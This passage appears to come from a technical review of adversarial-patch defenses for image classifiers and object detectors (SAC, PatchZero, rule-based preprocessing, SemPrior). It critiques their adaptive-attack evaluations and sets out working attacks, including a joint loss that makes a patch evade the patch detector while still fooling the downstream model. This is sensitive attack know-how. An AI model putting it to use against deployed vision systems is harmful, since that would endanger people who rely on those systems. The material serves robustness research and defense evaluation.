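| xView | 100 × 100 | 5.3% | 23.2% | 22.1% |

Knowing about SAC let the attacker lower mAP by a further 0.6 to 2.1 points. LGS lost 19.3 points under the identity attack on the same COCO images with 100 × 100 patches. On clean images, SAC's mAP equalled the undefended detector's on both datasets.

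Even the attack that ignores SAC leaves mAP below the clean score, and most of that gap probably comes from the black square SAC leaves behind, not from the patch. Liu and colleagues say SAC very rarely misses a patch entirely. More often the black square causes a false detection, especially on COCO, where it can look like a television, a traffic light or a suitcase. Sometimes it hides an object. Their tables don't include a score for images with a black square pasted directly in, which would show how much of the remaining gap the attack causes.

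On COCO, SAC scored higher under the plain STE attack with 100 × 100 patches than with 75 × 75 ones, which is one of the warning signs of a weak attack. The gap is only 0.4 points and the spread between runs was as large as 0.9, so this may well be chance. The U-Net, which was trained on 100 × 100 patches, may also detect that size best, and the attack could not make up the difference.

Liu and colleagues ran several further tests, and SAC held up in all of them. Against two other optimizers, DPatch and MIM, SAC kept more than 40% mAP on COCO. They also tried circular, elliptical and rectangular patches, for which they combined the completed mask with the raw one. With a different object detector, SSD, SAC scored 38.8% under 100 × 100 PGD patches, compared with 44.4% on clean images. These tests vary the patch, the optimizer and the downstream model, but presumably all use the same substitute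 gradient. If that gradient points in the wrong direction through SAC, a better optimizer will not correct it.

The test on real photographs is weaker evidence. It used APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed patches, each designed to make object detectors report an object of a chosen class. With a U-Net retrained for these photographs, SAC cut the attack success rate from 7.97% to 2.17%, or from 11 successes to 3 among the 138 photographs tested. The patches predate SAC and were built against other detectors.

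### What the ablation says about the attack

To show what each part of SAC contributes, Liu and colleagues also attacked versions with parts removed. The same experiments test the attack itself. All figures are mAP under adaptive attack.

| Version | COCO 75 × 75 | COCO 100 × 100 | COCO 125 × 125 | xView 100 × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 19.8% | 14.4% | 9.9% | 5.3% |
| U-Net trained on ready-made patches | 23.3% | 18.7% | 13.1% | 11.1% |
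| With self adversarial training | 41.5% | 40.5% | 36.6% | 15.4% |
| With shape completion (full SAC) | 43.6% | 44.0% | 39.2% | 22.1% |

Against the U-Net without self adversarial training, the attack brings COCO mAP to within about 3 to 4 points of the undefended detector. This shows that the STE gradient at the 0.5 threshold helps hide a patch from this U-Net and that the attack code has no major bug. Many evaluations of removal defenses do not establish this for their own attacks.

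This result can't be assumed to hold for the full defense. The weakened version includes only one of the five non-differentiable steps, so the result doesn't test the gradient estimators inside shape completion. Those estimators may matter a lot on xView, where shape completion adds 6.7 points against 100 × 100 patches and self adversarial training adds only 4.3. The gain from shape completion could come from masks that are harder to break, or from a gradient that gets worse as it passes through three more substitutes and omits the search over γ.

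An evaluator could help separate the two with little compute by optimizing patches against the version without shape completion and then testing them on the full pipeline. A patch defeats both versions if the segmenter marks none of its pixels, because shape completion can't start from an empty mask.

On COCO, by contrast, self adversarial training accounts for nearly all the gain. It adds 21.8 points with 100 × 100 patches without changing which steps lack a gradient, so the COCO result can't be due mainly to the clumsy handling of shape completion. Self adversarial training may well have made the U-Net harder to fool, since it trains the network on the output of a 200-step attack, and such training can produce real robustness.

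Adversarial training prepares the U-Net for almost exactly the search that the evaluation runs, with the same number of steps and the same step size. The training attack targets the U-Net's errors directly, while the evaluation attack reaches them only through the object detector's loss, using a gradient that has to estimate the effect of restoring a blacked-out pixel. If the U-Net is very confident, the slope of its final sigmoid is also small, so the gradient that could hide the patch may be weak compared with the ordinary gradient on pixels already exposed. An attack can therefore succeed against an easy U-Net and stall on a hard one even when there are plenty of patches that work.

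The test by Zimmermann and colleagues avoids this problem by planting a known solution and leaving the rest of the defended model unchanged. The ablation instead removes the part that makes optimization difficult, and optimization then succeeds.

### Signs of patches that the attack missed

Another experiment in the same paper gives direct evidence that the attack was not finding the best patches. On xView, Liu and colleagues limited how far the attacker could change each pixel, to mimic a stealthy attacker. SAC performed worse as the limit tightened, which they attributed to the patches becoming imperceptible. But every patch allowed under a limit is also allowed without one, so the strongest possible unrestricted attack would do at least as much damage as any restricted one. The unrestricted attack must have missed faint patches that the restricted attack found.

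The 22% to 24% on xView overestimates SAC's robustness, by an amount that depends on how much damage the faint patches did. SAC still did much better than no defense across a wide range of limits. A plausible explanation for the overestimate is that self adversarial training used unrestricted patches, so the U-Net learned to recognize bold noise, and the attack, free to use any pixel values, kept producing it.

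*Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) used a diffusion model to generate natural-looking patches that evaded SAC, possibly because SAC's U-Net was trained only on noisy patches. PGD adjusts pixel values directly and is unlikely to produce a picture of a dog, for example, so a PGD search leaves natural-looking patches unexplored.

Other groups have since had more success against SAC. Using the published weights, Zheng and colleagues replicated the adaptive attack described in the SAC paper and found that it easily bypassed SAC in their own benchmark. A later attack that jointly optimizes against the patch detector and the downstream model broke SAC on COCO.

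## PatchZero under a sigmoid approximation

Xu and colleagues developed PatchZero at almost the same time as Segment and Complete (SAC). Both defenses find the patch with a segmentation network trained on patches made to evade it. PatchZero has no shape completion, so an attacker has fewer steps to approximate, and Xu and colleagues approximated the threshold with a sigmoid instead of the identity. Their adaptive attack lowered ImageNet accuracy by 20 points more than the non-adaptive attack, whereas Liu and colleagues' adaptive attack on SAC lowered mAP by at most 2.1 points more than their non-adaptive one.

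### The pipeline and the sigmoid

PatchZero detects patches with PSPNet, a network that classifies every pixel of an image, using a ResNet-50 backbone pretrained on ImageNet. It thresholds the output at 0.5, slightly enlarges the resulting mask and fills the masked pixels with the mean colour. Image models usually subtract this mean from their input, so the filled pixels become zeros, which gives the method its name. Unlike SAC's shape completion, the detector assumes nothing about the patch's size or shape. It increases the number of parameters from 25.5 million to 72.2 million, but the time to process all 50,000 ImageNet validation images rises only from 8 minutes to 12.

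The adaptive attack is BPDA with a sigmoid at the threshold. For slope k, the stand-in's derivative at pixel i is

wᵢ = k · σ(k(sᵢ − 0.5)) · (1 − σ(k(sᵢ − 0.5)))

and the mask term of the gradient at input pixel j becomes

Σᵢ wᵢ gᵢ(cᵢ − xᵢ) · ∂sᵢ/∂xⱼ

The STE is the case where every wᵢ is 1. Xu and colleagues don't report the slope they used, though it can change the attack a good deal.

The paper also doesn't explain how the gradient passes through the enlargement of the mask. Enlarging by r pixels marks a pixel if any score within r pixels of it is above 0.5. Taking the highest score in that neighbourhood first and then thresholding gives exactly the same mask. A maximum has a usable derivative, so in this order only the threshold needs a differentiable approximation. If the attack instead takes the maximum over the thresholded 0/1 mask, all the marked pixels in a neighbourhood tie, and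 the gradient may go to a pixel whose score isn't the highest.

### Training in two stages

At the start of training, a detector hasn't learned what a patch looks like, so the derivative of its scores is close to random. Xu and colleagues point out that an adaptive attack sends the classifier's gradient through this detector and gets a misleading result. The formula suggests that the mask term causes this by adding noise. The detector leaves much of the patch uncovered, and there the direct term alone would produce a strong patch. Suppose the direct term at a pixel is +0.2 and the mask term is +0.5 or −0.5 at random. The total is +0.7 or −0.3, and since PGD uses only the sign, the pixel moves the wrong way half the time. The finished patch barely fools the classifier, and a detector trained on such examples learns to find patches that don't need removing.

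The two-stage schedule therefore starts with patches made by the downstream-only attack, which ignores the detector. Half of the training images carry a patch of random size and location, and the other half are clean. Once the detector begins to converge, its gradient can be used to make patches harder to detect, so training switches to the sigmoid attack. The attack makes new patches at every training step using the current weights, because a patch that evaded the detector earlier may not evade it after the weights change.

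Xu and colleagues list among their main contributions that the detector becomes robust after some rounds, even though the attacker moves last. They report that the patches changed over those rounds, from looking like ordinary patches to denser and more granular patterns.

But once training ends, the weights are fixed, and an attacker can try attacks that the training didn't include. The training loss may also fall either because the detector has learned to recognize evasive patches or because its scores have become so flat around them that the sigmoid attack no longer finds a useful direction. Only testing with a different kind of attack can distinguish these two cases.

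The second stage also seems to have lowered accuracy against ordinary patches by four or five points, in exchange for some gain against adaptive ones. In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues trained detectors solely on downstream-only patches, and ImageNet accuracy under the non-adaptive attack was about 81%. The detector that had gone through both stages scored 75.60% and 76.80% on the same kind of test.

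### ImageNet results and the perfect mask

The main ImageNet test used a ResNet-50 classifier, rectangular patches covering 2% of the image, and three attacks confined to the patch: PGD, AutoPGD and Carlini-Wagner (C-W in the table). AutoPGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses a refined loss. Carlini-Wagner looks for a small change that causes an error by a chosen margin.

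| Defense | Attack | Clean | PGD | AutoPGD | C-W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | 81.62% | 14.35% | 9.40% | 49.57% |
| Perfect mask | Ordinary | 81.60% | 81.42% | 81.34% | 81.37% |
| PatchZero | Downstream-only | 81.47% | 75.60% | 76.80% | 74.24% |
| PatchZero | Sigmoid BPDA | 81.48% | 55.46% | 70.02% | not reported |
| PatchCleanser | Ordinary | 80.54% | 64.30% | 63.57% | 73.12% |
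| PatchGuard | Ordinary | 60.40% | 49.41% | 48.91% | 56.95% |

A perfect mask barely lowers the classifier's accuracy, so nearly all of the accuracy PatchZero loses is due to failures of the patch detector. It loses 5.8 points under non-adaptive PGD and 4.5 under non-adaptive AutoPGD. Under the sigmoid attack, these losses rise to 26.0 and 11.3 points. PGD lowers the undefended classifier's accuracy by 67 points, so the adaptive version recovers almost 40% of that effect. This shows that the sigmoid approximation provides a useful gradient, which makes the evaluation more convincing in this respect than the early tests of DW and LGS.

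The result also changes the comparison with other defenses. PatchCleanser is a certified defense that covers each part of the image in turn, over two rounds, and compares the classifier's answers. Xu and colleagues report that PatchZero beats it by 13 points and PatchGuard by 26, but these margins come from the downstream-only rows. Under the sigmoid version of PGD, PatchZero is 9 points below PatchCleanser. This comparison isn't fair either, because nobody adapted the attack to PatchCleanser, which Xu and colleagues say would not be easy. PatchCleanser can still prove some of its answers, which PatchZero can't do. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* repeats the claim that PatchZero is state of the art.

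### Pascal VOC

The object detection test ran a Faster R-CNN detector on Pascal VOC, a dataset of photographs with 20 object classes. Each image had one 120 × 120 patch at a random location. AP50 is mAP at the usual overlap threshold of one half, AP75 uses a threshold of three quarters, and AP averages over a range of thresholds.

| Defense | Attack | AP | AP50 | AP75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No patch | 49.2% | 76.4% | 52.6% |
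| None | PGD | 6.5% | 10.9% | 6.7% |
| Perfect mask | PGD | 43.0% | 68.8% | 44.4% |
| PatchZero | No patch | 48.4% | 75.3% | 51.8% |
| PatchZero | PGD, downstream-only | 41.5% | 66.1% | 43.8% |
| PatchZero | PGD, sigmoid BPDA | 35.1% | 60.0% | 35.5% |
| JPEG compression | PGD, downstream-only | 30.0% | 48.1% | 32.3% |
| Adversarial training | PGD | 16.8% | 31.9% | 15.2% |

A perfect mask no longer restores the clean score, because a hole of this size hides objects or parts of them. PatchZero comes within 1.5 AP points of the perfect mask under the non-adaptive attack and within 7.9 points under the sigmoid attack. PatchZero under its adaptive attack also beats JPEG compression under an attack that ignores the compression, although this comparison favors JPEG.

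JPEG compression shows how unreliable a non-adaptive score can be, though. In the SAC experiments on COCO with 100 × 100 patches, Liu and colleagues measured 37.2% mAP for JPEG compression under an attack that ignored it and 18.0% under BPDA with the identity.

### One percent of the patch

On the aerial scenes of RESISC-45, where patches covered 9% of the image, the sigmoid attack lowered accuracy from 87.5% to 81.2% with PGD and from 85.0% to 76.4% with AutoPGD. Xu and colleagues measured how well the detector marked the patch pixels under AutoPGD. Recall fell from 99.8% to 98.8%, and precision stayed at 99.1%. It's odd that accuracy fell 8.6 points when recall fell only one. They think the 1% of patch pixels left uncovered, especially along the patch's edge, have some influence on accuracy.

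Images in which the detector missed the patch altogether can explain only a small part of the lost accuracy. Average recall was 98.8%, so such images make up at most 1.2% of the total. With a perfect mask the classifier scored 87.2%, so at least 10.8% of the images failed because of an imperfect mask. Even if every uncovered pixel was in one of those images, the masks left only about 11% of the patch exposed on average. For a 9% patch in a 256 × 256 image, which is roughly 77 × 77 pixels, that is a strip about two pixels wide around the edge.

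So a thin leak is enough in most cases, which is plausible because PGD can still optimize the exposed pixels.

The edge explanation has a problem, however. Enlarging a 77 × 77 mask by a single pixel on each side adds 312 pixels and would lower precision to about 95%, so a precision of 99.1% suggests that Xu and colleagues measured the mask before enlarging it. If so, the finished mask would have closed most gaps two or three pixels wide. Either the leaks that caused errors were larger holes in fewer images, or the enlargement was not part of the attacked pipeline. Repeating the attack with the mask enlarged by ten pixels instead of a few could help settle this. If accuracy returns to nearly 87%, the edge was the problem and is easy to fix. If it doesn't, the attack succeeds some other way.

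Xu and colleagues report recall for RESISC-45 but not for ImageNet, where the adaptive attack did the most damage. They suggest that the larger drop on ImageNet comes from the greater variety of its images, which is likely, but the mask's recall would show whether the detector missed whole patches or only their edges.

### Weak points in the attacks

The attack settings differ between tests. In the table, "Limit" is the most a pixel value may change from the original image, on a scale from 0 to 1.

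| Dataset | Attack | Limit | Step size | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, RESISC-45 | PGD | 1.0 | 0.01 | 100 |
| ImageNet, RESISC-45 | AutoPGD | 0.3 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Pascal VOC | PGD | 0.3 | 0.1 | 100 |
| UCF101 (video) | PGD and AutoPGD | 1.0 | 0.2 | 20 |

A limit of 0.3 rules out a white sticker on a black wall. It also makes the AutoPGD results hard to interpret. AutoPGD was stronger than PGD on the undefended ImageNet classifier, even with the tighter limit, but 14.6 points weaker against PatchZero. The limit may be the reason, or AutoPGD may work poorly with the sigmoid gradient. Testing AutoPGD with a limit of 1.0 would distinguish these explanations, but Xu and colleagues don't report that result.

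Both attacks had the full range on UCF101, a set of short clips of human actions, so the results there suggest how they might compare on ImageNet. AutoPGD left PatchZero with 73.27% accuracy when the patch covered 5% of the frame and 76.24% at 10%, compared with 81.68% and 82.67% under PGD. If AutoPGD were also stronger on ImageNet, a full-range AutoPGD attack would lower accuracy below 55.46%.

On RESISC-45, AutoPGD with the 0.3 limit reduced accuracy to 76.4%, while PGD with no effective limit reduced it to 81.2%. As with SAC on xView, a tighter limit can't help an attacker, so PGD missed patches that worked.

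The video results also show accuracy rising with patch size, a warning sign of a weak attack. Xu and colleagues write that larger patches made stronger attacks, but with PatchZero in place, neither PGD nor AutoPGD was stronger with larger patches. The test had only 202 videos, and the increases were two videos for PGD and six for AutoPGD, so chance could explain them.

On Pascal VOC, steps of 0.1 within a 0.3 limit are coarse, allowing each colour value at most seven levels when the attack starts from the clean image. Evading the patch detector while still fooling the object detector probably requires finer adjustments, and Liu and colleagues used steps ten times smaller. On ImageNet the PGD step was fine enough, but 100 steps of 0.01 let a pixel cross its range only once, with none left to reverse direction. Xu and colleagues show no results for longer runs, though these would have been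 feasible on a subset of images. At PatchZero's reported speed, the forward passes for 1,000 steps on 1,000 images take about four hours on one GPU.

The patch locations were random, so the evaluation doesn't measure robustness to a real attacker, who would choose them. In one of the illustrated failures, the detector missed a patch that resembled the texture of the background, so an attacker would do well to look for a textured background first.

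The ImageNet table has no result for an adaptive Carlini-Wagner attack, and that gap may matter more than any of the above. Carlini-Wagner is the weakest of the three attacks against an undefended classifier but the hardest for PatchZero to stop. Xu and colleagues explain that its patches are subtler, whereas PGD patches have high pixel values and stand out from natural images. In their transfer test, a detector trained only on AutoPGD patches scored 66.97% under Carlini-Wagner patches, compared with 81.13% under AutoPGD. That detector failed to prevent about 45% of the damage that Carlini-Wagner patches can do, even though the attack was not designed to evade it. Training on Carlini-Wagner patches raised the score to 77.41%. An adaptive version would start from patches that are already faint and make them harder to detect.

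Taken together, the published ImageNet results give a tighter bound than any single column, even without new attacks. PGD lowered PatchZero's accuracy by 26.0 percentage points from its clean value, and AutoPGD lowered it by 11.5. Nobody has published how many images both attacks broke. If both used the same patch locations and neither corrected an error the classifier makes on clean images, PatchZero classifies between 44.0% and 55.5% of images correctly under both attacks.

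Xu and colleagues also tested a patch detector trained on square patches against diamonds, octagons and rectangles in Dynamic APRICOT, an object detection benchmark. The attack reduced the undefended object detector's mAP from 27.33% to 0%, while the detector defended by PatchZero scored 20.67%. They don't say whether the attack's gradients went through the patch detector, so the result supports the claim that the patch detector generalizes to new shapes but is little evidence of robustness to adaptive attackers.

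### Sigmoid or identity

Xu and colleagues write that SAC's designers used the identity to estimate the gradient of the binary mask. This is the STE at the threshold, not the cruder identity for the whole pipeline. Xu and colleagues believe it is weaker than their own sigmoid, but they did not test this. SAC's code was not out at the time, and the two groups had used different datasets and attack settings. If they are right, SAC's 44.0% on COCO would be partly due to a poor gradient estimate.

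The difference between the two is entirely in the weights wᵢ, which depend on the slope and on how confident the detector is.

| Detector's score | STE | Sigmoid, k = 1 | Sigmoid, k = 10 | Sigmoid, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 1 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 11.8 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.33 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.00002 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.07 | about 10⁻⁹ |

With a slope of 1, the sigmoid's gradient is about a quarter of the STE's. When the patch is fully masked, the direct term is zero and PGD uses only the sign of what remains, so the two attacks take practically the same steps. They differ only when part of the patch is exposed. The sigmoid then gives less weight to uncovering more of the patch and more to improving the part already visible. An attack with an unscaled sigmoid in the backward pass is therefore very close to the STE attack, which Xu and colleagues consider weaker.

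Steeper sigmoids behave differently from the STE because they give more weight to pixels that are nearly unmasked. Suppose the detector scores pixel A at 0.55 and pixel B at 0.95, and exposing either helps the attacker equally. Brightening some patch value lowers A's score at a rate of 1 and raises B's at a rate of 2. The STE adds these up as 1 − 2 = −1 and darkens the value, which lowers B's score. The sigmoid with slope 10 weights them as 2.35 × 1 − 0.11 × 2 ≈ 2.1 and brightens the value, which lowers A's score. The sigmoid looks clearly better here because, in steps of 0.01, it brings A to the 0.5 threshold after 5 steps, while the STE needs 23 steps to bring B there.

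PatchZero enlarges its mask. Suppose A and B are neighbouring masked pixels, and B's score is further above the threshold. Lowering only A's score below the threshold doesn't expose A, because the enlarged mask around B still covers it. The attack has to lower both scores, but a steep sigmoid gives B almost no gradient until its score is near the threshold. If the detector is confident across the whole patch, there may be no pixels near the threshold. The STE is probably the better choice there, and the sigmoid is probably better along an edge where the detector is uncertain.

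The experiments also don't show whether the sigmoid is a better estimator than the STE. On Pascal VOC, the sigmoid attack lowered PatchZero's AP50 by 6.1 points more than the downstream-only attack did, a larger gain than the STE attack made on SAC. Both tests used Faster R-CNN, but they differed in patch detector, training and limits on the patch. The STE did defeat SAC's U-Net before self adversarial training, so the small drop for full SAC may reflect the training rather than the estimator. Liu and colleagues did not try a sigmoid among their alternatives to the STE.

 

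Liu and colleagues have since published their code, so one can now compare the STE with sigmoids of several slopes on both pipelines, keeping the strongest patch for each image. An attacker can also lower the detector's scores directly, which doesn't require the threshold's derivative, and an attack of that kind later broke PatchZero on Pascal VOC.

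## The attack on the patch detector and the downstream model together

Liu and colleagues attacked their own defense end to end, using a substitute for the threshold's derivative, and so did Xu and colleagues. In *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing*, Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues (2024) optimized a single patch to fool the patch detector and the object detector at once. With 100-pixel patches, the attack reduced SAC's mAP on COCO from 53.6% to 6.2% and PatchZero's on Pascal VOC from 68.9% to 7.0%, both at the usual overlap threshold of 0.5.

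These results contradict the claims made for the two defenses. Liu and colleagues had reported superior robustness "even under strong adaptive attacks", and Xu and colleagues had reported that their detector learned to find adaptive patches. *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* (2024) had warned that defenses of this type add a second model, which may also be vulnerable to adversarial examples.

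Xu and colleagues also call their sigmoid attack a joint attack, because its gradient passes through both networks. Here, "joint attack" means only an attack whose loss has a separate part for each network.

### Two conditions that need no stand-in

If every score is at or below the threshold τ, the hard mask is 0 everywhere, and the cleaned image x′ is the attacked image x. A patch therefore beats the pipeline if it meets two conditions:

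- sᵢ(x) ≤ τ at every pixel i
- the downstream model makes an error on x

Neither condition mentions the mask or the fill. The patch detector and the downstream model are ordinary networks, so a white-box attacker can compute exact gradients for both. The simplest loss that combines them is

J(z) = L(x) − λ Σᵢ max(0, sᵢ(x) − τ)

where x contains the patch z, L is the downstream model's loss on the unmasked image, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The attacker maximizes J with PGD. The threshold is now just a number that the scores have to get below, and the attacker never needs the derivative of the jump.

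When the penalty reaches zero, J equals the loss of the real pipeline. While it is positive, J says little about the real pipeline.

This also lets the attacker ignore the other non-differentiable steps. SAC's shape completion produces nothing from an empty raw mask, so the attacker needs no differentiable stand-ins for the tests on candidate squares or the search over γ. In PatchZero, enlarging an empty mask leaves it empty. The same code can attack both defenses once the attacker swaps in the right detector. Each step takes about as much computation as a BPDA step, which also runs both networks forward and backward.

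### Why an end-to-end attack can stall

The STE uses the downstream model's gradient at the cleaned image to estimate how useful it would be to uncover a pixel, but that gradient may give no information about the effect of the whole patch.

Suppose the patch has two pixels, u and v. The detector scores each one as in the one-pixel example, with s = σ(4(x − 0.5)), and the defense sets any pixel that scores above 0.5 to 0. Suppose also that the downstream loss is the product of the two cleaned values, so the patch does harm only if neither pixel is masked. The attacker's best patch is then u = v = 0.5, which escapes the mask and gives a loss of 0.25.

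If both pixels start at 0.8, the defense blanks them and both cleaned values are 0. The slope of the loss with respect to either cleaned value is the other cleaned value, so it is also 0. The STE multiplies this slope by the detector's derivative and gets 0, so the attack never moves. Using a sigmoid of any slope in the backward pass also gives 0, as does treating the whole pipeline as the identity. The attack fails because it has no information about what the patch would do if the defense let it through, not because the stand-in for the threshold is poor.

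The joint attack computes the loss at the actual pixel values, both 0.8. With λ = 2, the gradient for u is 0.8 from the downstream loss and −1.42 from the penalty, a total of −0.62. Three steps of 0.1 lower both pixels to 0.5, where they pass through the defense.

| Attack | One pixel: gradient at 0.8 | Outcome | Two pixels: gradient at 0.8 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STE at the threshold | −0.57 | reaches 0.5, unmasked | 0 | stays at 0.8, masked |
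| Joint loss, λ = 2 | −0.42 | reaches 0.5, unmasked | −0.62 | reaches 0.5, unmasked |
| Joint loss, λ = 1 | +0.29 | climbs to 1.0, masked | +0.09 | climbs to 1.0, masked |

With one pixel, the joint loss has no advantage over the STE because the loss is a straight line, with the same slope at the blank pixel as everywhere else. The joint attack still steps back and forth across the threshold after reaching it, so it also has to keep the best patch it has found.

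In a real network the gradient at the blank square is rarely exactly zero, but it can point the attack in the wrong direction. Suppose each pixel on its own lowers the loss slightly, so that the loss is uv − 0.1(u + v). Uncovering both pixels at 0.5 still raises the loss to 0.15. But the slope at the blank patch is −0.1 for each pixel, so the STE's mask term is −0.1 × (0 − 0.8) × 0.71 ≈ +0.06. The attack therefore brightens both pixels, which raises their mask scores.

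An end-to-end attack also optimises the patch's content slowly, because only unmasked pixels get the direct gradient. If the mask covers 99% of a 42 × 42 colour patch, about 53 of its 5,292 values get that gradient. The joint attack computes the loss L on the unmasked image, so all 5,292 values get it at every step, whether or not the detector finds the patch.

In PatchZero's results on aerial scenes, the sigmoid attack seems to have this limitation, since it left recall at 98.8%. A joint attack that succeeds in the way described above would drive recall towards zero.

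### Choosing the weight

The attacks with λ = 1 in the table fail because the downstream loss outweighs the penalty, so the attack builds a powerful patch that the defense removes. If λ is far too large, the patch gets past the detector but doesn't affect the downstream model. PGD makes λ harder to choose because it uses only the sign of the total gradient, so the larger of the two gradient terms alone decides the direction at each pixel value.

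The right λ also depends on whether the attacker sums or averages the excess over the detection threshold. Suppose a 100 × 100 patch scores 0.93 throughout and the threshold is 0.5. The excess is 0.43 per pixel, which sums to 4,300 but averages 0.43. A weight that works with the sum is therefore 10,000 times too small for the average. An evaluator who tries only one value of λ has little evidence that the joint attack fails.

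One remedy is to adjust λ during the attack, raising it while the detector still marks the patch and lowering it once the mask is empty. The attacker can also drop λ and step against the detector when any score is above the threshold, and against the downstream model otherwise. In both examples above, this rule brings the pixels from 0.8 to 0.5 in three steps without any tuning. On a real patch it may waste steps near the threshold, where a step against one model can undo the last step against the other.

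### How the scores compare with the original evaluations

The table compares results under the joint attack with those the designers measured. All figures are mAP, with an overlap threshold of 0.5 for Pascal VOC.

| Measurement | SAC on COCO | PatchZero on Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Designers, no patch | 49.0% | 75.3% |
| Designers, attack ignores the defense | 45.0% | 66.1% |
| Designers, adaptive attack | 44.0% | 60.0% |
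| Joint attack, starting figure | 53.6% | 68.9% |
| Joint attack, final figure | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| Designers, attack on the undefended detector | 14.4% | 10.9% |

The starting figures were measured in a different set-up from the designers' own. On COCO, 53.6% is higher than the score Liu and colleagues measured with no patch, so the two groups must have used different images, weights or scoring. On Pascal VOC, 68.9% falls between Xu and colleagues' clean score and their score under the non-adaptive attack. Their patches were 120 × 120 pixels, which is 44% more area than a 100 × 100 patch, so a non-adaptive attack with the smaller patch would probably leave the score near 68.9%. The starting figure is therefore probably a score under that attack. If so, the fall to 7.0% measures what the attacker gained by taking the defense into account. If it is a clean score, the fall also includes the damage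 that any patch does by covering part of the scene.

How the starting figures are interpreted matters less than the final figures, which are lower than the designers' scores for object detectors with no defense. This is surprising because a patch that leaves the mask empty would do the same damage to an undefended detector. The designers' PGD runs against the undefended detector, which left scores of 14.4% and 10.9%, may have either missed stronger patches or used a setting that was easier for the detector. Alternatively, some patches may have made the defense erase real objects, which can push a defended model's score below an undefended one's.

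The joint loss may therefore not explain the whole gap. If Feng and colleagues also searched longer or tuned the steps better, an STE attack with the same effort might have closed part of it. Running the STE, a sigmoid and the joint loss on the same copies, with equal numbers of steps, would separate the effect of the loss from that of any extra effort. This distinction doesn't matter for whether the defenses are robust.

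A flawed copy of a defense could make the attack look more effective than it is. This is unlikely to explain the result for SAC, since Zheng and colleagues also got past it using the published weights. The PatchZero result is less certain because the defense's resistance depends on its second training stage, and a copy that went through less of that stage would be easier to break.

The result is more surprising because SAC's self adversarial training attacked the U-Net's scores directly, much as the penalty in a joint loss does. But a longer search, or one from another starting point, can find patches that did not appear in training.

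### Keeping the patch inside the rules

The 2022 version of the same paper attacked a different kind of defense, with explicit rules in place of a trained patch detector. The idea behind it was to change any input as little as possible until it looks like normal data. Since nobody can do that directly, the preprocessing enforced three rules that limit what an attacker may use:

- a limit on the frequency content of image regions, measured with the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which separates smooth areas from busy ones
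- a limit on hue and saturation (HSV)
- a limit on anomalous colours (CA)

An attacker doesn't need a penalty term to get past rules like these, because keeping the patch within the set of images that pass them leaves the preprocessing little to remove. Feng and colleagues tried this in two ways on images from CARLA, a driving simulator. The clamping attack takes an ordinary gradient step and then forces the patch's pixels back within the colour rules, which amounts to PGD with a different projection. The grayscale attack makes the patch grey from the start and removes the perturbation from a cross through its middle, because the frequency and colour rules use sliding windows.

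Clean mAP was 44.67% with or without the rules, and an attack on the undefended object detector reduced it to 19.33%.

| Rules in force | Non-adaptive attack | Grayscale attack | Clamping attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCT | 33.67% | 31.33% | 18.33% |
| DCT and HSV | 44.33% | 36.67% | 44.67% |
| DCT, HSV and CA | 44.33% | 38.00% | 43.33% |

(With only the DCT rule in force there is no colour rule to satisfy, so in that row the "grayscale" patch keeps its colours and the clamping attack skips its colour clamps.)

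With all three rules in place, the non-adaptive attack had almost no effect. The grayscale attack recovered about a quarter of the effect that the attack had on the undefended detector, 6.67 of 25.34 points. The defense kept most of its protection against the attacks tested.

The clamping attack was adaptive, but it would have misled an evaluator. Under the DCT and HSV rules it left mAP at exactly the clean score, which made the defense look perfect. The grayscale attack lowered mAP by 8 points, and the clamping attack could have found similar patches, since a grey patch has no saturation to clamp. It probably failed because the gradient repeatedly pushes the patch toward strong colours and the clamp removes them, so many steps cancel out. A patch that is grey by construction has only a third as many values to adjust, but its steps don't cancel in this way.

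The attack on CARLA mostly made the object detector report objects that weren't there. Without a defense, the detector reported 0.81 false objects per image on clean data and 7.2 under attack, while the share of real objects that disappeared rose only from 43.72% to 44.89%. With all the rules in force, the grayscale attack produced 3.3 false objects per image. *I Don’t Know You, But I Can Catch You* argues that most earlier defenses focus on patches that hide objects and offer little evidence about patches that make objects appear, which was the main effect of the CARLA attack.

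Feng and colleagues expected better attacks on their rules, and suggested running more steps, cleaning up only small, well-chosen parts of the patch, and adding the rules to the attacker's loss instead of clamping after every step. Their later joint attack does the last of these, with a trained detector in place of the rules. The attacker has little choice but to put a trained detector in the loss, because there is no formula for the nearest patch that a neural network won't flag, whereas clamping a colour to a saturation limit takes one line of code.

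### SemPrior

The 2024 version describes the properties of removal defenses in a common framework called OODSmoother. "OOD" stands for out of distribution, meaning unlike the data a model was trained on. If a defense removes only what looks out of place, an attacker should look for patches that the defense mistakes for normal content, and the joint attack does this.

The framework also led Feng and colleagues to develop their own defense, SemPrior. They argue that trained patch detectors struggle to learn semantic priors (expectations about what the things in a scene are and how they normally look), and that a defense works better when its designers build these priors in explicitly. *False Positives Matter* attributes a different fault, marking harmless regions as patches, to a lack of semantic understanding.

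A patch may contain anything, including a piece of an ordinary photograph. A detector that looks only for the noisy texture of optimized patches has no basis for marking a photographic one, and a detector that marks everything suspicious will blank out real objects. Knowing that a patch of fur does not belong on a traffic sign could help with both problems. But this prior gives no protection against a patch whose content fits the scene, and an attacker who knows about the prior will look for such a patch.

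Feng and colleagues report gains of up to 40% from SemPrior alone and up to 60% when they combined it with existing defenses. These are the best results from several settings, and their size depends on whether the percentages are points of mAP or relative increases. A gain of 60 points would raise PatchZero from 7.0% to 67.0% on Pascal VOC, close to its starting figure. SAC on COCO could not gain that much, because 6.2% plus 60 points is well above its starting figure of 53.6%. A relative gain of 60% would raise PatchZero from 7.0% to only 11.2%, so the defense would still be broken.

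Points are the more natural reading, and they would make SemPrior a large improvement under attack. SemPrior then has to meet the same standard as the defenses that the joint attack broke. A fair test gives SemPrior its own term in the attacker's loss, tries several weights for it, and checks whether the detector's scores change. Optimizing a patch against SAC alone and then testing it on SAC with SemPrior would only repeat the non-adaptive test, in which SAC had looked strong.

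## Pipelines that inpaint the masked region

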